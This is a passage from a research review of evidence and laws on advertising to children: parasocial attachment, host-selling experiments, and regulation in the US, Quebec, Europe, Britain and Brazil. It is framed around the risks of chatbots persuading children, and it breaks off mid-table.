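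Adults can partly override implicit persuasion, but they do so less when they are tired or hurried, or have no reason to suspect persuasion. There was much less evidence on children. Nairn thought it reasonable to assume that they were similar, but acknowledged that nobody had tested whether children of any age could override it. She also thought that digital marketing probably persuades children without their awareness, and called for research to confirm this.

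Ambler, a defender of advertisers, questioned in *Whose minds are messed up?* (2008) whether there was a credible case for special codes to protect children. Nairn and Fine replied in *Not seeing the wood for the imaginary trees* that he had misunderstood much of their argument. But implicit persuasion also affects adults, which is a difficulty for their position. If it is unfair because people can't defend themselves against it, it is still unfair after they turn 13 or 18. Nairn accepts that her argument has implications for marketing to adults.

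Implicit persuasion would matter for chatbots if a child's good feelings about the conversation carried over to whatever the chatbot mentioned. Nairn expected it to be strongest where marketing was hard to recognise, rewarding and endlessly repeated. A chatbot could easily meet all three conditions, but her evidence came from brands and images, not from conversations.

### Are teenagers harder to persuade?

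Livingstone and Helsper (2006) reviewed research on food advertising and found no support for the belief that it influences younger children more than teenagers, as it should if understanding advertising protected them. They suggest that different kinds of persuasion work at different ages because older children know more about advertising. A jingle or a celebrity may win over a young child, while a teenager who pays more attention to what is said may be persuaded by an argument that seems good to her. This would explain why the effect does not fade as understanding grows, but Livingstone and Helsper proposed it to make sense of existing findings and did not test it.

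A larger review for the World Health Organization, *Association of Food and Nonalcoholic Beverage Marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022), reached a compatible result. It pooled 80 studies with 19,372 participants and found that food marketing increased how much children ate and how often they chose the marketed food. The effect on eating did not vary reliably with the average age of the children in a study. Those averages ran only from about 4 to 14 in the studies of eating, and from 4 to 12 in the studies of food choice, so the review can't show how a 16-year-old compares with a 10-year-old.

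The evidence on teenagers alone is narrow. Packer and colleagues included only seven studies in which every participant was over 12, five on e-cigarettes in the United States and two on pizza-making games in the Netherlands. Two of the e-cigarette studies used the largest sample, 3,665 Americans aged 13 to 17. Teenagers in that sample who watched four television commercials for e-cigarettes had more favourable attitudes to the product than those who watched none. The pizza games did not change attitudes to the brand. In a separate analysis by age, Packer and colleagues found that advertising improved attitudes in both children up to 12 and teenagers, but this does not show that it affected them equally.

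In some studies, older children favoured the advertised brand less than younger children did, but this alone does not show that they were more resistant to advertising. In a British experiment with 940 children aged 6 to 14, the older ones knew more about persuasion and liked the advertised brand, Coco Pops, less. In Chile, researchers showed 376 children aged 9, 12 or 15 a film containing scenes with McDonald's products. The older the children were, the more of them recognised the advertising and the fewer preferred the brand. But a 14-year-old may like a chocolate cereal less than a six-year-old does for reasons unrelated to advertising. To show greater resistance, researchers would have to compare children who saw the advertisement with children of the same age who did not, and find that it changed attitudes less among the older ones.

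Even recognition does not always improve during the teenage years. Dutch researchers showed 406 teenagers a YouTube video without telling them that Fanta had sponsored it. Those aged 12 to 14 recognised it as advertising more often than those aged 15 and 16.

Nairn goes further and suggests that teenagers may have less control over implicit persuasion than ten-year-olds. Puberty makes young people more responsive to rewards, including social ones, while the brain systems that restrain impulses mature more slowly. Her hypothesis is reasonable, but she inferred it from research on brain development, not from experiments comparing how teenagers and younger children respond to marketing.

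A rule that stops at 12 or 13 therefore can't be justified by saying that older children can defend themselves. It might still be justified on fairness grounds, a question Livingstone (2009) raises in *Debating children's susceptibility to persuasion*. One could argue that it is wrong to persuade children who can't tell they are being persuaded, whether or not knowing would lead them to resist. But the age limit should then depend on when children recognise the particular kind of persuasion, which can be well after 12 if nothing identifies it as persuasion.

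The evidence also does not require the same rules for a 15-year-old as for a five-year-old. In *A Review of the Effects, Uses and Interpretations of Commercial Messages*, written for the British government, McDermott, Hastings and colleagues (2008) concluded that understanding advertising does not protect children from its influence. They also thought that keeping young people away from marketing until adulthood would be neither possible nor desirable, because young people need to learn to deal with it. Teenagers have more reason than small children to make their own choices, and mistakenly buying a soft drink matters less than developing a nicotine habit.

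The claim that teenagers need no protection has very little support. Packer and colleagues recommend that restrictions on marketing unhealthy products cover adolescents too, and the e-cigarette experiments are a good reason to agree. A company that lets 13-year-olds use its chatbot cannot cite this research to show that they are old enough to resist what the chatbot says.

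## What changes when the persuader is someone the child likes?

Few of the experiments on whether understanding persuasion protects children from it considered how the children felt about the persuader. A child may see through a stranger's sales pitch and still go along with the same pitch from someone she likes. Before chatbots, the persuader a child liked was usually a cartoon character, a television presenter or a YouTuber. Studies of these figures are the closest precedent for persuasion by a chatbot the child likes.

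### How children become attached to someone on a screen

Researchers distinguish parasocial relationships from parasocial interaction, the impression that a person in a video is talking to you. The impression ends with the video, but over many videos it can grow into a relationship. This takes time because the child must get to know the person, form opinions about him and begin to feel close to him, much as she would with a friend she knew in person (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020, *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*).

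*Tweens’ Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* (Tolbert and Drogos, 2019) surveyed 161 American children aged 9 to 12, of whom 92% named a favourite YouTuber. Over half scored above 4 on a five-point scale of how strong their relationship with that YouTuber was. High scores were easy to get, since one of the scale's five statements was that the child liked their favourite YouTuber. Scores were higher among children who spent more time on YouTube, who thought the YouTuber was like them, or who found the YouTuber funny. Following the YouTuber on other platforms made no difference.

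The survey also asked about replies, which matter here because a chatbot always replies. Children who had received answers to their private messages reported a stronger relationship with the YouTuber, while answers to public comments made no difference. But only 5.5% of the children, eight or nine of them, had ever received a private answer. The other coefficients that Tolbert and Drogos report with this result are also identical to those for a different outcome, the wish to be like the YouTuber. The result may therefore not concern the relationship.

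Some children feel close to a YouTuber who never answers them. For *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, Coates, Hardman and colleagues (2020) interviewed 24 children aged 10 and 11 in Liverpool. One boy said that writing to his favourite YouTuber was "like sending a text to your best friend", although he had never had a reply. Another, whose love of dinosaurs other people thought weird, looked up to a YouTuber who shared it.

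### Why affection might make persuasion easier

A child who is attached to someone watches them more, and probably more closely, so she sees more of whatever they promote. Tolbert and Drogos cite research in which children were more likely to learn a school lesson from a familiar character than from an unknown one, and there is no obvious reason why learning from an advertisement should be different. Watching closely doesn't necessarily make her more critical. Moses argued that a child who is absorbed in something may not use what she knows about persuasion.

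A child may also be more likely to believe someone she likes. Lou and Kim (2019), in *Fancying the New Rich and Famous?*, surveyed 500 Americans aged 10 to 19 about their favourite social media influencers. Those who thought the influencer trustworthy reported a stronger parasocial relationship, and those with a stronger relationship were more interested in buying what influencers promoted. A survey can't show which came first, and a teenager who already enjoys shopping may seek out influencers who recommend things. Parents seemed to have little influence, since neither their rules about social media nor their conversations about it were linked to the strength of the relationship.

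A child may want to please someone she likes, or to be like them. With a YouTuber, wanting to be like him is presumably the more common motive, since he will never know whether she bought the chocolate spread.

Finally, affection may change what the child does after recognising a sales pitch. Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite an experiment with a sponsored episode of Oprah Winfrey's talk show. A notice about the sponsorship made viewers who did not find Winfrey very credible less willing to accept her claims about the product, but it had no such effect on viewers who did.

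Helping children to recognise an advertisement should help them resist it if a familiar character mainly disguises the advertisement, but it will help much less if affection for the character makes them care less that they are seeing one.

### The Flintstones and their cereal

The main experiment on host-selling comes from Kunkel's (1984) dissertation, *Children's understanding of television advertising*, already mentioned for its results on recognition. Kunkel tested 152 children in Los Angeles, 72 aged 4 or 5 and 80 aged 7 or 8, and also measured how much they wanted the product. Almost nobody had studied host-selling, probably because American broadcasters' own code had banned it until shortly before the experiment.

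Each child watched an eleven-minute Flintstones or Smurfs cartoon, a five-second announcement of the break and then a cereal commercial. The Flintstones advertised Fruity Pebbles and the Smurfs advertised Smurfberry Crunch. In the host-selling condition, the same characters appeared in the cartoon and the commercial. In the other condition, Kunkel swapped the two commercials, so both groups saw the same material in different pairings.

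He tested recognition in two ways. The child first retold the cartoon's story using five photographs, one of them from the commercial, and passed if she could tell that it did not belong. The interviewer then showed her that photograph and asked whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else.

| | Ages 4–5, different characters | Ages 4–5, same characters | Ages 7–8, different characters | Ages 7–8, same characters |
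|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the commercial from the story when retelling it | 31% | 24% | 64% | 42% |
| Identified the commercial when asked | 91% | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask their mother for it (1 to 4) | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

Familiar characters made the commercial harder for both age groups to recognise, though Kunkel had expected this only of the younger children. The characters made the cereal more attractive only to the older children. The published article, *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988), reports the same two results. The girl in the dragon example is seven, so she belongs to the older group, in which host-selling had both effects.

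The younger children gave the cereal almost the highest possible rating even when the characters were different, so the experiment could hardly have detected an increase, and their scores do not show that they were immune. The older children were less keen than the younger ones when the characters were different, but just as keen when the characters were the same.

The evidence that the older children wanted the cereal more varies in strength across measures. For both liking and asking, Kunkel gives a p-value of 0.01 for the interaction between age and host-selling, which tests whether host-selling affected the two age groups differently. But the F statistic he reports for liking, 3.71, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When the children chose between three cereals, only slightly more picked the advertised one after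 host-selling (67%) than after the ordinary commercial (62%).

It is also unclear whether failing to recognise the commercial made the older children want the cereal more, since the younger children were confused too but did not want it more. The familiar characters had no measurable effect on whether children in either age group understood what the commercial was meant to get them to do.

In an earlier experiment, in 1975, Charles Atkin showed children aged 3 to 7 the Flintstones cereal commercial during either a Flintstones or a Bugs Bunny programme. According to Kunkel, those who saw it with the Flintstones were no more likely to mistake it for part of the programme, but they wanted the cereal more. Atkin may have missed some confusion, because he relied on the children's memory and analysed all the ages together. Together, the two experiments suggest that a familiar character does more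 than disguise the advertisement. They do not establish that affection is the reason, since eleven minutes of the Flintstones might simply remind a child of Flintstones cereal.

Some of the younger children in Kunkel's study wanted a character's cereal without seeing it advertised. Of the 17 who watched the Smurfs cartoon followed by the Flintstones commercial, eight chose Smurfberry Crunch and seven chose the advertised Fruity Pebbles. When the Flintstones cartoon was followed by the Smurfs commercial, only two of 17 chose Fruity Pebbles. The eight who chose Smurfberry Crunch may have preferred the Smurfs, or they may have noticed that the name on the box matched the characters they had just seen.

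A famous presenter does not always make an advert more persuasive. In another of Atkin's experiments, an astronaut sold cookies no better than an ordinary man, but 40% of the children said they did not much like astronauts. Ross and colleagues, however, found that a famous racing driver made boys aged 8 to 14 keener on a model racing car. The boys aged 11 to 14 understood the persuasive intent better and were more sceptical of the claims, but they wanted the car no less. This fits the idea that recognising persuasive intent matters less when the child admires the speaker, though admiring a racing driver differs from feeling that he is a friend.

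### When attached children know that it is advertising

Boerman and van Reijmersdal measured children's attachment to a persuader directly. They showed 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12, at three schools, a three-and-a-half-minute video by Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers. In the video, he decides to eat more healthily and cooks fish fingers with his girlfriend, naming the brand three times. For about half the children, chosen at random, the video began with a ten-second notice, in large white letters on a black screen, saying that the brand was paying him to advertise.

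The children answered questions on six-point scales, most of which ran from "no, certainly not" to "yes, certainly". Two questions covered whether they recognised the advertising, three covered selling intent (for example, whether the video was meant to make people buy the fish fingers), and three covered persuasive intent (for example, whether it was meant to make people like them). The researchers also asked how much the children liked the brand and the video, and whether they would like the fish fingers for dinner that day. They measured attachment with five questions, including whether the child wanted to be like Enzo Knol and whether the child would be sorry if he stopped making videos.

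The notice worked only for children who could later recall its content, about half of those who saw it (28 children). They averaged 3.9 on understanding selling intent, against 2.7 for children who saw no notice. They also scored higher on recognising advertising (5.1 against 3.6) and understanding persuasive intent (4.5 against 3.3). Children who saw the notice but could not recall it did not differ reliably from those who never saw it.

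Even the children who remembered the notice liked the brand just as much, on average, as those who had not seen it (4.46 and 4.45). The role of attachment became clear only when the researchers estimated how much the notice changed liking for the brand by helping children understand that the video was meant to sell fish fingers. Among children with low attachment to the YouTuber (a score of about 1.6), this understanding lowered liking by roughly one point on the six-point scale. At moderate attachment (2.5), it lowered liking by about 0.6. At strong attachment (4.0), the estimate was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

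"Strong" attachment is relative in this study, because a score of 4 corresponds to "yes, maybe" and 60% of the children never or almost never watched Enzo Knol's videos. The study therefore provides little evidence about devoted fans, who are the better comparison for a child who has talked to the same chatbot for months.

The result is also statistically fragile. The researchers tested whether attachment changed the effect of three kinds of understanding on three outcomes, and only one of the nine tests was positive. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.79, where zero would mean no difference. They found no sign that attachment affected how much the children wanted the fish fingers for dinner. Children who better understood selling intent tended to want them less, and this link was not reliably weaker among the more attached children.

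Dividing the children by whether they remembered the notice is also a problem, because those who remembered it may already have been more attentive or known more about advertising. Boerman and van Reijmersdal found a weaker version of the same pattern when they compared everyone who saw the notice with everyone who did not. They measured attachment after the video, so the notice could have influenced those answers too. They cite an earlier experiment in which a notice indirectly weakened children's sense of connection with a YouTuber by making them dislike the advertising and trust him less.

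One experiment with one YouTuber and one brand of fish fingers can't settle whether affection weakens the protection that understanding gives, but it is a reason to test the idea on children who are much more attached to the persuader.

### "You don't know who's doing it"

The Liverpool interviews suggest how affection might lower suspicion. Coates and colleagues showed the children six minutes of a video in which the YouTuber Alfie Deyes and his family celebrate World Nutella Day, then interviewed them in groups of four. Many of the children were sceptical and said that Deyes praised Nutella because he was paid to. One girl suspected that the fruit was there to make the chocolate spread look healthy.

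The children were less suspicious when asked to imagine their own favourite YouTuber promoting Nutella. One girl said hers "always gives her honest opinion". Another thought YouTubers worked better than television commercials because you might know the person on YouTube, whereas with adverts "you don't know who's doing it". Coates and colleagues conclude that YouTubers persuade children partly because they are not strangers.

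Not all the children agreed. One boy thought even a random stranger could get people to try a new food by recommending it. Another pointed out that anyone who hated Deyes might start to hate Nutella too. Some believed the video would influence other people but not themselves, although one boy admitted his mouth was watering.

The study interviewed 24 children, and some of the promotions they discussed were ones they had only imagined. The interviewer had also told them that the video contained marketing, so they were probably more alert to it than they would have been at home. Their answers are good evidence of how children explain their trust, but they can't show how much that trust changes what children eat or buy.

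Experiments show that influencer marketing can affect children's choices, but they don't show that attachment is the reason. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of digital game-based...* (Evans, Christiansen and colleagues, 2023) combined 20 studies of food marketing by influencers or in digital games. The marketing raised the odds of a favourable response to the product by a factor of 1.74 and increased how much children ate by 0.37 standard deviations. Limited evidence showed no clear increase in children pestering their parents. Because the review pools influencers with games, some of the effect comes from marketing that may have nobody for the child to like.

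### Characters that press the child

Unlike television characters, characters in apps can react to what a child does. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, Radesky and colleagues (2022) examined 133 apps used by a sample of 160 children whose average age was four.

In 25 of the apps (19%), characters encouraged the child to buy something. In 33 (25%), they urged her to keep playing or showed disapproval when she stopped. In *My Talking Tom 2*, the character asked "Do you want to give up?" when a player chose not to go on to the next level. Another game sent a notification that people were protesting the player's absence.

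The researchers' counts of these features in the apps do not show how attached the children were to the characters or how often they did what the characters wanted. The designs seem to rely on a child's wish to please, or at least not to disappoint, a character she likes. A chatbot could appeal to the same wish in its own words and adjust the appeal to her answer. But this has the least evidence of all the ways affection might increase influence, because none of these studies tested whether children buy things or keep playing to please a character.

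## Why did governments restrict advertising to children, and what did they forbid?

Governments were protecting children from traders long before television. In 1874 the British Parliament passed a law to stop merchants from talking children into purchases and debts, according to Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004), in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*. Television then brought sales pitches into the home, and by 1977 American children saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, according to *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, a talk by Westen, the official who ran the most ambitious American attempt at regulation.

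Supporters of restrictions have relied on six arguments, each of which supports a different kind of rule. For example, concern about tooth decay doesn't justify banning toy commercials, and the concern that six-year-olds can't recognise a commercial doesn't justify shielding 15-year-olds from advertising.

### The arguments for restriction

The argument from unfairness is that companies should try to persuade only people who can recognise the attempt, and that young children cannot. If both claims are true, advertising to a five-year-old is wrong even when the product is harmless and nobody buys it. Wilcox and colleagues, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA), relied on this argument when they called such advertising inherently exploitative. The argument applies only to children too young to recognise the type of advertisement in question.

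The argument from harm assumes that too much of a product is bad for children, that advertising makes them consume more of it, and that restricting the advertising would make them consume less. The last assumption needs its own evidence, because a company that loses its television slots can spend the money on packaging or price cuts instead. Consumer groups used this argument in the 1970s when they petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to ban television advertisements for sugary snacks. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *FTC Children's Advertising*, the petitions covered programmes directed at children and programmes whose audience was at least half children. The argument applies whether or not children recognise that something is an advertisement, which is an advantage because recognising it seems to protect them little.

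Advertisers also get parents to spend money by appealing to their children. Wilcox and colleagues cite several studies in which parents and children often came into conflict after a parent refused to buy something the child had seen advertised. McDermott and colleagues found evidence that children from poorer families make more of these requests, which adds to the strain on the parents who can least afford to say yes. This conflict and strain would be a reason to protect both parents and children even if the child understood the commercial perfectly. But children argue with their parents about many things, so the argument needs evidence that advertising causes more quarrels rather than just changing what they are about.

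In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, issued a policy statement on children's television that ruled out host-selling, in which a programme's host pitches products to viewers. Its reason was partly about trust. The lawyer Angela Campbell, quoted in CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017), explains that children trust more readily than adults and so are more vulnerable to a host's pitch. On this view, a presenter should not use the trust gained by entertaining a child to sell her things. Westen recalls a psychologist saying that a very young child watching a Sugar Frosted Flakes commercial feels that Tony the Tiger loves her, is her friend and wants her to grow up as big and strong as he is. Tony belonged to the cereal company, so his friendship with the child was part of the advertisement from the start.

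Some people want to protect children from advertising in general, not only from particular tricks or products. Farida Shaheed, then the United Nations special rapporteur on cultural rights, recommended in a 2014 report to the General Assembly that states ban all advertising to children under 12, in every medium, and all advertising in schools. This reflects the view that children should have times and places in which nobody is selling to them. Wilcox and colleagues make a similar point about schools, which children have to attend and where they can't walk away from an advertisement. Experiments can do little to confirm or refute this argument, because it depends mostly on what one thinks childhood is for.

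The newest argument concerns personal data. European legislators wrote in a recital, or explanatory preamble, to the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 that children deserve specific protection because they may know less than adults about the risks of data processing and about their own rights. This applies particularly when companies use children's data for marketing or to build profiles of them. A profile may also help an advertiser find the wording or the moment that works on one particular child, which would be a problem even if a parent had agreed to the data collection.

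### The case against

Opponents usually argue first that young children don't buy cereal themselves, so misleading a child can do little damage unless an adult agrees to buy it. Westen replies that the industry would hardly spend $15 billion a year on advertising to children if parents made all the decisions, and that deceiving a child is wrong whether or not she has a parent. His second reply seems stronger. A parent's refusal limits the harm from the product, but it also starts the quarrel, and it doesn't address the complaint that a company misled the child.

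Another objection is that children learn to deal with advertising by seeing it. McDermott and colleagues describe a tradition of research that treats children as skilled, "empowered" consumers, a view that marketers like. The researchers partly agree, because children pick up technical knowledge from commercial messages that can help their families choose what to buy. They also cite an estimate that 80 to 90% of new food products fail within a year, which is evidence against the idea that marketers can make children want anything. But they conclude that children should learn in a protected environment, with controls on marketers.

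Broadcasters had a more practical objection. The networks asked the FTC what incentive they would have to make programmes for very young children if a rule removed the advertising. Westen privately thought that the FCC could require stations to carry such programmes without commercials, but the FTC could not promise that the FCC would do so. The objection is serious where advertising pays for most children's television, but weaker in a country whose public broadcaster already makes children's programmes.

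### From psychological evidence to a recommendation

The APA's governing council set up its task force in 2000, partly because some psychologists were uneasy about colleagues who advised companies on advertising to children. The six members met three times and reported in February 2004.

The task force began with the finding that most children under seven or eight do not recognise persuasive intent, and concluded that such children tend to accept commercials as truthful and unbiased. It then applied a long-standing principle of American policy that an advertisement is unfair if its intended audience cannot identify it as an advertisement. No commercial can meet this standard when its audience cannot recognise persuasive intent, so the task force recommended restricting television advertising during programmes directed at, or mainly watched by, children aged eight and under.

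Without the legal principle, the psychological evidence would show only that young children misunderstand commercials, as they misunderstand many things, and the remedy might have been to teach them about advertising. The task force had little faith in such lessons because there was hardly any evidence that they protected young children and good theoretical reason to doubt that they could. It also thought that lessons put too much responsibility on the child.

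The choice of age is the weakest part of the reasoning. The task force acknowledged that most studies had tested only whether a child recognised selling intent, which is the easier of the two to grasp, and it called for more research on children over eight. Its limit was therefore the age up to which it thought the evidence was strong. It did not claim that nine-year-olds could protect themselves from advertising.

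The report went beyond its evidence in two places. It recommended restricting all advertising in schools for children aged eight and under, although it had found only two empirical studies of commercialism in schools. It also claimed that a restriction would put the United States alongside Australia, Canada, Sweden and Great Britain. But only Quebec had a general ban in Canada, and British commercial channels still carried advertisements during children's programmes. No American regulator has adopted its recommendation on television advertising.

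### What the FTC's staff proposed in 1978

A quarter of a century earlier, the FTC's staff had drawn on much of the same psychology and asked for more. Their three main proposals, as Westen describes them, were:

- a ban on all television advertising to children too young to understand its selling intent;
- for children of roughly 8 to 11, a ban on television advertising for highly sugared products that damage teeth, such as sweets;
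- for children from about eight upwards, nutritional warnings in advertisements for other sugared products such as soft drinks, or separate counter-advertisements at the advertiser's expense.

The staff argued that advertising to the youngest children should be banned because it was unfair and deceptive. Their case for banning advertisements for sweets was based on harm, and they cited figures including an average of fourteen decayed teeth by the age of eighteen. They also claimed that older children know they are watching an advertisement but cannot weigh the pleasure of a sweet against tooth decay years later. The staff's proposed limits on host-selling and on the number of advertisements in children's programmes attracted less attention.

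The FTC may act only against practices that are unfair or deceptive. Westen emphasises deception, which under the agency's precedents includes leaving out an important fact. The FTC had stopped advertisers from dressing actors as doctors, because viewers would wrongly assume that doctors recommended the product. A child who does not know she is watching an advertisement lacks an even more basic fact. In their critical essay *The “kid vid” crusade*, Mnookin and Foote (1980) maintain that the staff relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents and looser limits. The staff argued both grounds, but the emphasis mattered because Congress later barred the agency from relying on unfairness in this proceeding.

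The staff found it much harder to write the rule than to justify it. One option was to ban advertising in any programme with a large enough share of very young viewers. A threshold of half the audience would have covered only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. Covering Saturday morning cartoons would have required a threshold of about 19%, and more than 80% of the audience would then have been older children and adults. The staff could not go by popularity either, because young children's favourite programme was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for adults.

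Sweets were also hard to define. The staff tried a definition based on chocolate, then came across a Swedish study that apparently linked eating more chocolate with less tooth decay. Dried fruit and potato crisps turned out to be among the worst foods for teeth because of how they stick. For soft drinks, the staff could not prove that advertisements had given children lasting false beliefs about nutrition. The FTC closed the proceeding in 1981 without adopting a rule, which Westen attributes mainly to politics.

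### American limits on minutes and hosts

The FCC's rules for television are far more modest. In a 1974 statement, the FCC applied the separation principle, which requires broadcasters and publishers to keep advertising apart from other content and make it recognisable as advertising. Stations had to mark the breaks in children's programmes, typically with a short announcement. The Children's Television Act of 1990 also limited advertising in programmes made mainly for children aged 12 and under to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, and these limits still apply. They don't help a child to recognise the commercials that remain, and are easiest to understand as a compromise between reducing commercial pressure and keeping the programmes funded.

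The ban on host-selling is narrow because it does not cover a character's appearances in advertisements during other programmes. Fred Flintstone may not sell cereal in a break in *The Flintstones*, but he may during another cartoon, even though a child presumably likes him just as much there. The rule makes sense if its main aim is to stop children confusing programmes with advertisements, but it leaves a large gap if the aim is to protect a child's trust in Fred.

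The FCC later extended the idea to the web. A station may not show a web address during or next to a children's programme if the site's pages about that programme use one of its characters to sell products.

Some European countries have gone further. The American review *Food Marketing to Children and Youth* (National Academies, 2006) reports that Finland prohibited sales pitches by familiar cartoon characters and that Denmark kept figures and puppets from children's programmes out of advertisements. These rules apply wherever the character appears, so they fit the argument from trust better than the American rule does.

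### Quebec's ban and its three factors

Quebec passed its Consumer Protection Act in December 1978, the year of the FTC proposals, and the act came into force in April 1980 (Government of Canada, 1986). Section 248 forbids commercial advertising directed at anyone under 13, for any product and in any medium, apart from exceptions set by regulation. The ban is still in force, and the province's consumer agency, the Office de la protection du consommateur, oversees compliance.

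The act defines an advertisement as a message intended to promote goods, services or an organisation in Quebec. This definition does not mention payment. The people who design, distribute, publish or broadcast the message are responsible along with the merchant.

To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, section 249 requires a look at its context, and at three factors in particular: the nature and purpose of the product, the way the message presents it, and the time or place at which it appears. No factor is necessarily decisive. Office de la protection du consommateur's *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012), a guide for businesses, explains how the factors combine for television:

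| Product | Under-13s are more than 15% of the audience | Under-13s are 15% of the audience or less |
|---|---|---|
| Made essentially for children, such as toys | Forbidden | Forbidden if the presentation appeals to children |
| Strongly appealing to children but not only for them, such as fast food | Forbidden if the presentation appeals to children | Forbidden if the presentation appeals to children |
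| Of no particular appeal to children, such as cleaning products | Forbidden if the presentation appeals to children | Allowed |

The 15% threshold is flexible. For a very popular programme, 10% may be enough, because a tenth of a huge audience is still a lot of children.

Merchants can't escape the ban by labelling an advertisement as meant for adults. In one of the agency's invented examples, a dairy prints a colouring book with coupons for strawberry milk, marks it "for parents" and hands it out at a children's day camp. The agency would treat this as forbidden advertising to children because the product and the presentation both appeal to them.

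Quebec was able to set a lower audience threshold than the 19% that had seemed excessive to the FTC's staff for two reasons. Children under 13 make up a much larger part of the audience than children under seven or eight. The Quebec ban also removes only particular advertisements, whereas the FTC option would have removed all advertising from a programme, so a cartoon in Montreal can still carry a commercial for floor cleaner if it isn't designed to appeal to children.

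The exceptions cover children's magazines, shows for children, and shop windows, displays and packaging. Advertisers who use them still may not urge a child to buy something or to ask someone else to buy it. A cereal box may show elves and princesses, but it may not tell the child to ask her mother for the most fun cereal in the world. In a magazine, a company may not promote its product with a character whom children know from their programmes, though it may use a mascot created to advertise that product. The argument from trust makes this distinction look strange, because a child can be as fond of a mascot like Tony the Tiger as of a programme character like Fred Flintstone.

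The agency also allows campaigns that teach children safe or healthy habits, as long as they don't promote a brand. For example, an advertisement may tell children to wear a bicycle helmet but may not promote a particular brand of helmet. Quebec thus restricts selling to children but largely permits other kinds of persuasion.

### Sweden and Norway

Sweden's legislature confined its ban to broadcasting. The relevant provisions of the Radio and TV Law of 1996, translated into English in *Ban on Advertising to Children*, prohibited television advertisements that aimed to capture the attention of children under 12. They also prohibited all advertising immediately before or after a programme mainly for those children, including advertisements for products such as car insurance. Swedish law also bars people and characters with a prominent role in young children's programmes from appearing in television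 advertisements.

The present act (in English, Mediemyndigheten's *The Swedish Radio and Television Act*, 2010) keeps the age limit of 12. When the government introduced the bill, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the bill would allow product placement in some programmes but never in those mainly for children under 12. The advertising ban has never applied to channels that broadcast to Swedish viewers from other European countries.

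Norway's Broadcasting Act similarly forbids both advertising in connection with children's programmes and advertising aimed specifically at children. In October 2025 Norway added a ban on marketing certain unhealthy foods and drinks to anyone under 18. That ban is based on harm and also applies outside broadcasting.

### The European Union's rules

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 contains a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator need not prove that anyone was misled. Item 28 bans advertisements that directly exhort children to buy a product or to persuade their parents or other adults to buy it for them. The directive does not define "children". An advertiser may not tell a seven-year-old to buy a plush dragon or to ask her grandmother for it, but may tell her that it now comes in purple. The rule addresses the strain that children's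 requests put on families more directly than any broadcast ban, but it covers only the most explicit wording.

A separate directive on audiovisual media protects everyone under 18. On television, video-on-demand and video-sharing services, it forbids advertisements that exploit the special trust minors place in parents, teachers or other persons. Few provisions state the argument from trust so openly. Parents and teachers are adults with authority over the child, and the directive leaves it unclear whether "other persons" could include a cartoon character.

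Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, is the main provision on personal data. A platform may not show a user advertisements based on profiling with her personal data once it is aware "with reasonable certainty" that she is a minor. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as her interests or behaviour. The platform may still show her the same toy advertisement as everyone else, or one chosen because she is reading a page about dragons. The act does not require platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, which protects privacy but gives companies little reason to check users' ages.

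To address the same worry, the American law COPPA generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13, including data for targeted advertising. Under the European rule, by contrast, neither the minor nor a parent can consent to the profiling.

### Britain's restrictions on less healthy food

On 5 January 2026 Britain began enforcing restrictions based almost entirely on preventing harm. Television channels and regulated on-demand services may not show advertisements for less healthy food and drink between 5.30am and 9pm. Companies may not pay to advertise these products online at any hour.

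The rules cover a product only if it meets two tests. It must belong to one of 13 categories, which include soft drinks, crisps, breakfast cereals and pizza. It must also be classed as less healthy by a nutritional score, which means 4 points or more for food and 1 point or more for a drink. The score adds points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and salt, and subtracts points for protein, fibre, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. By using this score, regulators avoid the difficulty the FTC staff had in defining sweets.

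Parliament wanted to reduce childhood obesity, but the restrictions apply whether or not an advertisement is directed at children. A commercial for a sugary cereal cannot run at noon even if it is aimed at pensioners. This removes the problem of mixed audiences by restricting what adults see as well, which legislators may find easier to accept for crisps than for toys. The exemptions are wide. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees may continue advertising, and larger ones may promote a brand as long as the advertisement does not identify a less healthy product. The online ban covers only paid advertising, so a company can still post about its chocolate on its own website or social media account.

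### Brazil's rules

Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 reflects the argument from unfairness. It classes advertising that takes advantage of a child's lack of judgement and experience as abusive, and forbids it. Brazilian law defines a child as someone under 12.

In 2014 Conanda, Brazil's national council for the rights of children and adolescents, issued Resolution 163, which treats as abusive any marketing directed at a child to persuade her to consume a product or service. It lists signs of such marketing, including childish language, bright colours, children's songs, cartoons, collectable gifts, and presenters or characters who appeal to children. Quebec's agency looks for many of the same signs. The resolution has less legal weight than a statute, and advertisers dispute whether it binds them.

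The Digital ECA, a newer statute in force since March 2026, covers online services that minors are likely to use. It forbids using profiling, emotional analysis, or virtual or augmented reality to target commercial advertising at anyone under 18. The ban on emotional analysis goes beyond the wording of the European rule because it names a technique for working out how a child feels, not only the use of the child's data.

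### The laws side by side

The reasons in this table are those that best fit each rule's design. Legislators often had more than one.

| Law | Age limit | Reason | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FCC policy statement, 1974 | Programmes for children aged 12 and under | Unfairness; abuse of trust | Separation of advertising from programmes; ban on host-selling in or next to the character's own programme |
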